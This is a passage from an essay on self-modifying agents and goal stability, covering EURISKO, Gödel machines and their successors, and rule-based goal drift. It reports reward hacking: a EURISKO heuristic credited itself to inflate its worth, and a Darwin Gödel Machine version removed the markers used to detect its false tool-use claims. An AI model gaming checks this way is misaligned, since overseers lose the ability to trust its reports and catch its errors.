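The proof assumes that what happens to the agent depends on its outward actions and not on how it has modified itself. This assumption fails in Parfit's and Kavka's cases, because the robber responds to the man's state of mind and the billionaire responds to the woman's intention. Suppose a rival offers to forfeit five extra games if an inspection shows that the chess program no longer cares about winning. By the program's present utility function, replacing that function is now worth 5 + 0.3 = 5.3, while keeping it is worth 1.8. A realistic agent would make the change, for the same reason that the man with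 the safe takes the drug. An agent that judges the future by its present goals therefore won't make changes that are harmful by those goals, but it may still replace the goals.

### EURISKO, the Gödel machine and their successors

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early program that changed its own heuristics. It used them to explore subjects such as mathematics and circuit design. Because it stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, it could also apply them to one another, and it could generalize, narrow or combine them. It gave each heuristic a number for its worth. With EURISKO's help, Lenat designed fleets that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller* in 1981 and 1982.

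Lenat also reported that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Its worth no longer measured its usefulness, as it was supposed to, because heuristics could affect how the program awarded credit. Another heuristic called for the removal of every heuristic the program had created, and it was one of the first to be removed.

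Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has a much stricter safeguard. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It can even rewrite its utility function, but as Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions*, it must first prove that the change is useful by its present utility function, so it resembles a realistic agent. However, such proofs are very hard to find, and most useful changes to a complicated program have no available proof.

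In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. This coding agent, built on a language model, edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming problems, and keeps an archive of them to build on. Its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the researchers wanted it to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims, which is close to what EURISKO's heuristic did.

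Later in 2025, Schmidhuber and others introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects versions to develop further based on how well their descendants do, because a version that scores well doesn't always lead to the best successors. In *Hyperagents*, from 2026, Zhang and colleagues also let the program edit its own method of making edits. Both systems still rely on performance tests, which are only stand-ins for what the researchers want.

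### Changing a heuristic that is part of a goal

A Gödel machine can use its utility function to judge any change to its heuristics. According to shard theory, people's goals are partly made of their heuristics. An agent like this may have no separate standard for judging such changes.

The distinction between policy and utility function is also less sharp than it looks. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy selects and none to anything else. If this function described Okafor's goals, every change of habit would be a change of goal, and she would never want to change a habit. But she does want to stop reaching for patients' wrists, so her goals aren't just a restatement of her habits.

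For other people, the answer depends on the heuristic. Ana can lower the price of her house and keep her goal, but Ben can't, because his price is part of his goal. Lindqvist is a harder case, because her goal of protecting overlooked patients grew out of three rules: call whoever has waited longest, listen to relatives, and worry about patients who don't complain.

Suppose she considers dropping the first rule. If she now has the goal itself in mind, she can ask whether overlooked patients would be better off without the rule, and she can drop the rule while keeping the goal. But if her concern for these patients consists only of the three rules, she can judge the first rule only by the other two, and dropping it changes what she cares about, at least slightly.

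A series of such changes could take her far from her goal. She might drop the rule about waiting times because it sometimes puts a healthy man ahead of a quiet patient who is seriously ill. Later she might stop watching for quiet patients because their relatives usually speak up for them. Each change looks reasonable by the rules she still has, but she now listens only to relatives and will miss patients who come in alone. If she still has the goal in mind, she can notice this and bring back one of the old rules, but the rule about relatives alone gives her no reason to.
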